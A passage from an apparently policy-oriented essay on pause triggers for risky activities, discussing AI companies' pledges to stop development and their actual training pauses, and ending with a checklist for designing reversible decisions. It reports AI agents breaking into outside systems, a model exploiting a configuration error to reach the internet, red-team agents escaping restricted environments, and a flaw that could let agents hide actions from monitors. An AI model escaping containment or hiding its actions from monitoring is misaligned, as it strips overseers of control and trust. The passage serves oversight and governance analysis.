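The higher trigger is cheaper on average if the chance that skills are really falling is above about 12%. It will also look worse, because in a typical decade when skills hold steady it would produce several false alarms, and each would give the agency's critics a reason to abolish it. The agency could reduce this problem by responding to the first alarm with a cheap step, such as a second reading within two weeks, and hiring only once a fall is confirmed.

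The director may also do nothing. To guard against that, the agency can reverse the default, as an expiry clause does, so that the hiring money is released on 1 November unless the director publishes a decision to withhold it, with reasons.

### Companies' commitments to stop

AI companies have made promises that resemble triggers, but they wrote the conditions themselves. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

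The case for the change is that if one developer stops while its rivals carry on, a less careful developer may build the dangerous system just as soon. But a trigger that applies only to a company with a comfortable lead won't apply when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic did stop some work later that year, saying on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

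OpenAI paused training twice after incidents involving its models. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and on 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

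That pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't disclose this until 23 October. If a government or another company had slowed its own work in response, it would have spent those 22 days relying on a pause that had already ended.

OpenAI used the time to rehearse a failure by setting teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws nobody had known about. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws and had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is good evidence that rehearsals are useful, since the company would probably not have found the flaws by reviewing its plans.

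Outsiders could check only part of this. Two safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several other vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

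The pauses show that a leading developer can stop training within days and is willing to when its own security has failed. A short pause can still be long enough, if the repair took 11 days. But both pauses began after agents had already got out, so neither tested a trigger that fires in advance. They also delayed OpenAI by weeks without losing it its position in the market. Nobody has yet seen a company keep a promise to stop when stopping would clearly have let a rival overtake it, and the one company known for such a promise withdrew it before facing that choice.

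Governments can make voluntary triggers more reliable while leaving the decision to pause with the company. They could require the company to announce a pause on the day it starts and again on the day it ends, and to have an outside evaluator confirm the repairs before it resumes. They could also require that any weakening of a trigger take effect only after one full lead time. For example, if a government needs 18 months to extend chip monitoring and a company gives 18 months' notice that it will no longer pause, the government can still replace the company's promise with a rule before the promise expires.

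### A checklist

1. **State the reversal.** Write down who would act, what they would restore, by when, at what cost and with what probability of success.
2. **Find what closes the way back.** Check for copying, physical spread, sunk capital, growing adoption, lost skills, legal commitments and organised interests.
3. **Estimate the closing date as a range.** Note which input moves it most.
4. **Measure the lead time.** List the steps, including funding and legal notice, and rehearse at least one of them.
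5. **Set the risk tolerance and work out the last start date.** If it has passed, calculate the chance of success from starting today before giving up.
6. **Compare acting now with waiting.** Say who will learn what during the delay, and count lasting losses on both sides.
7. **Add the cheap safeguards before signing.** Put notice periods, inspection rights, data formats and removal money into the contract or licence.
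8. **Put any restraint through the same steps.** Decide what should happen if it lapses by accident, and whether its equipment or powers would outlast a repeal.
9. **Choose an indicator that an outsider can measure.** Fix how often, and who pays for the measurement.
10. **Set the trigger level.** Allow for the lead time, the time to decide, the gap between readings and measurement error. Compare the cost of a false alarm with that of a missed one.
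11. **Name who acts, by what date and with what money.** Make the reversal start by default if that person does nothing.
12. **Agree how the reversal can end.** Name who confirms that the conditions for resuming have been met, and publish the date.
13. **Review the trigger every year.** Do it sooner if a new training method, a change of supplier or a break with a host government alters the closing date or the lead time. Delay any weakening by at least one lead time.
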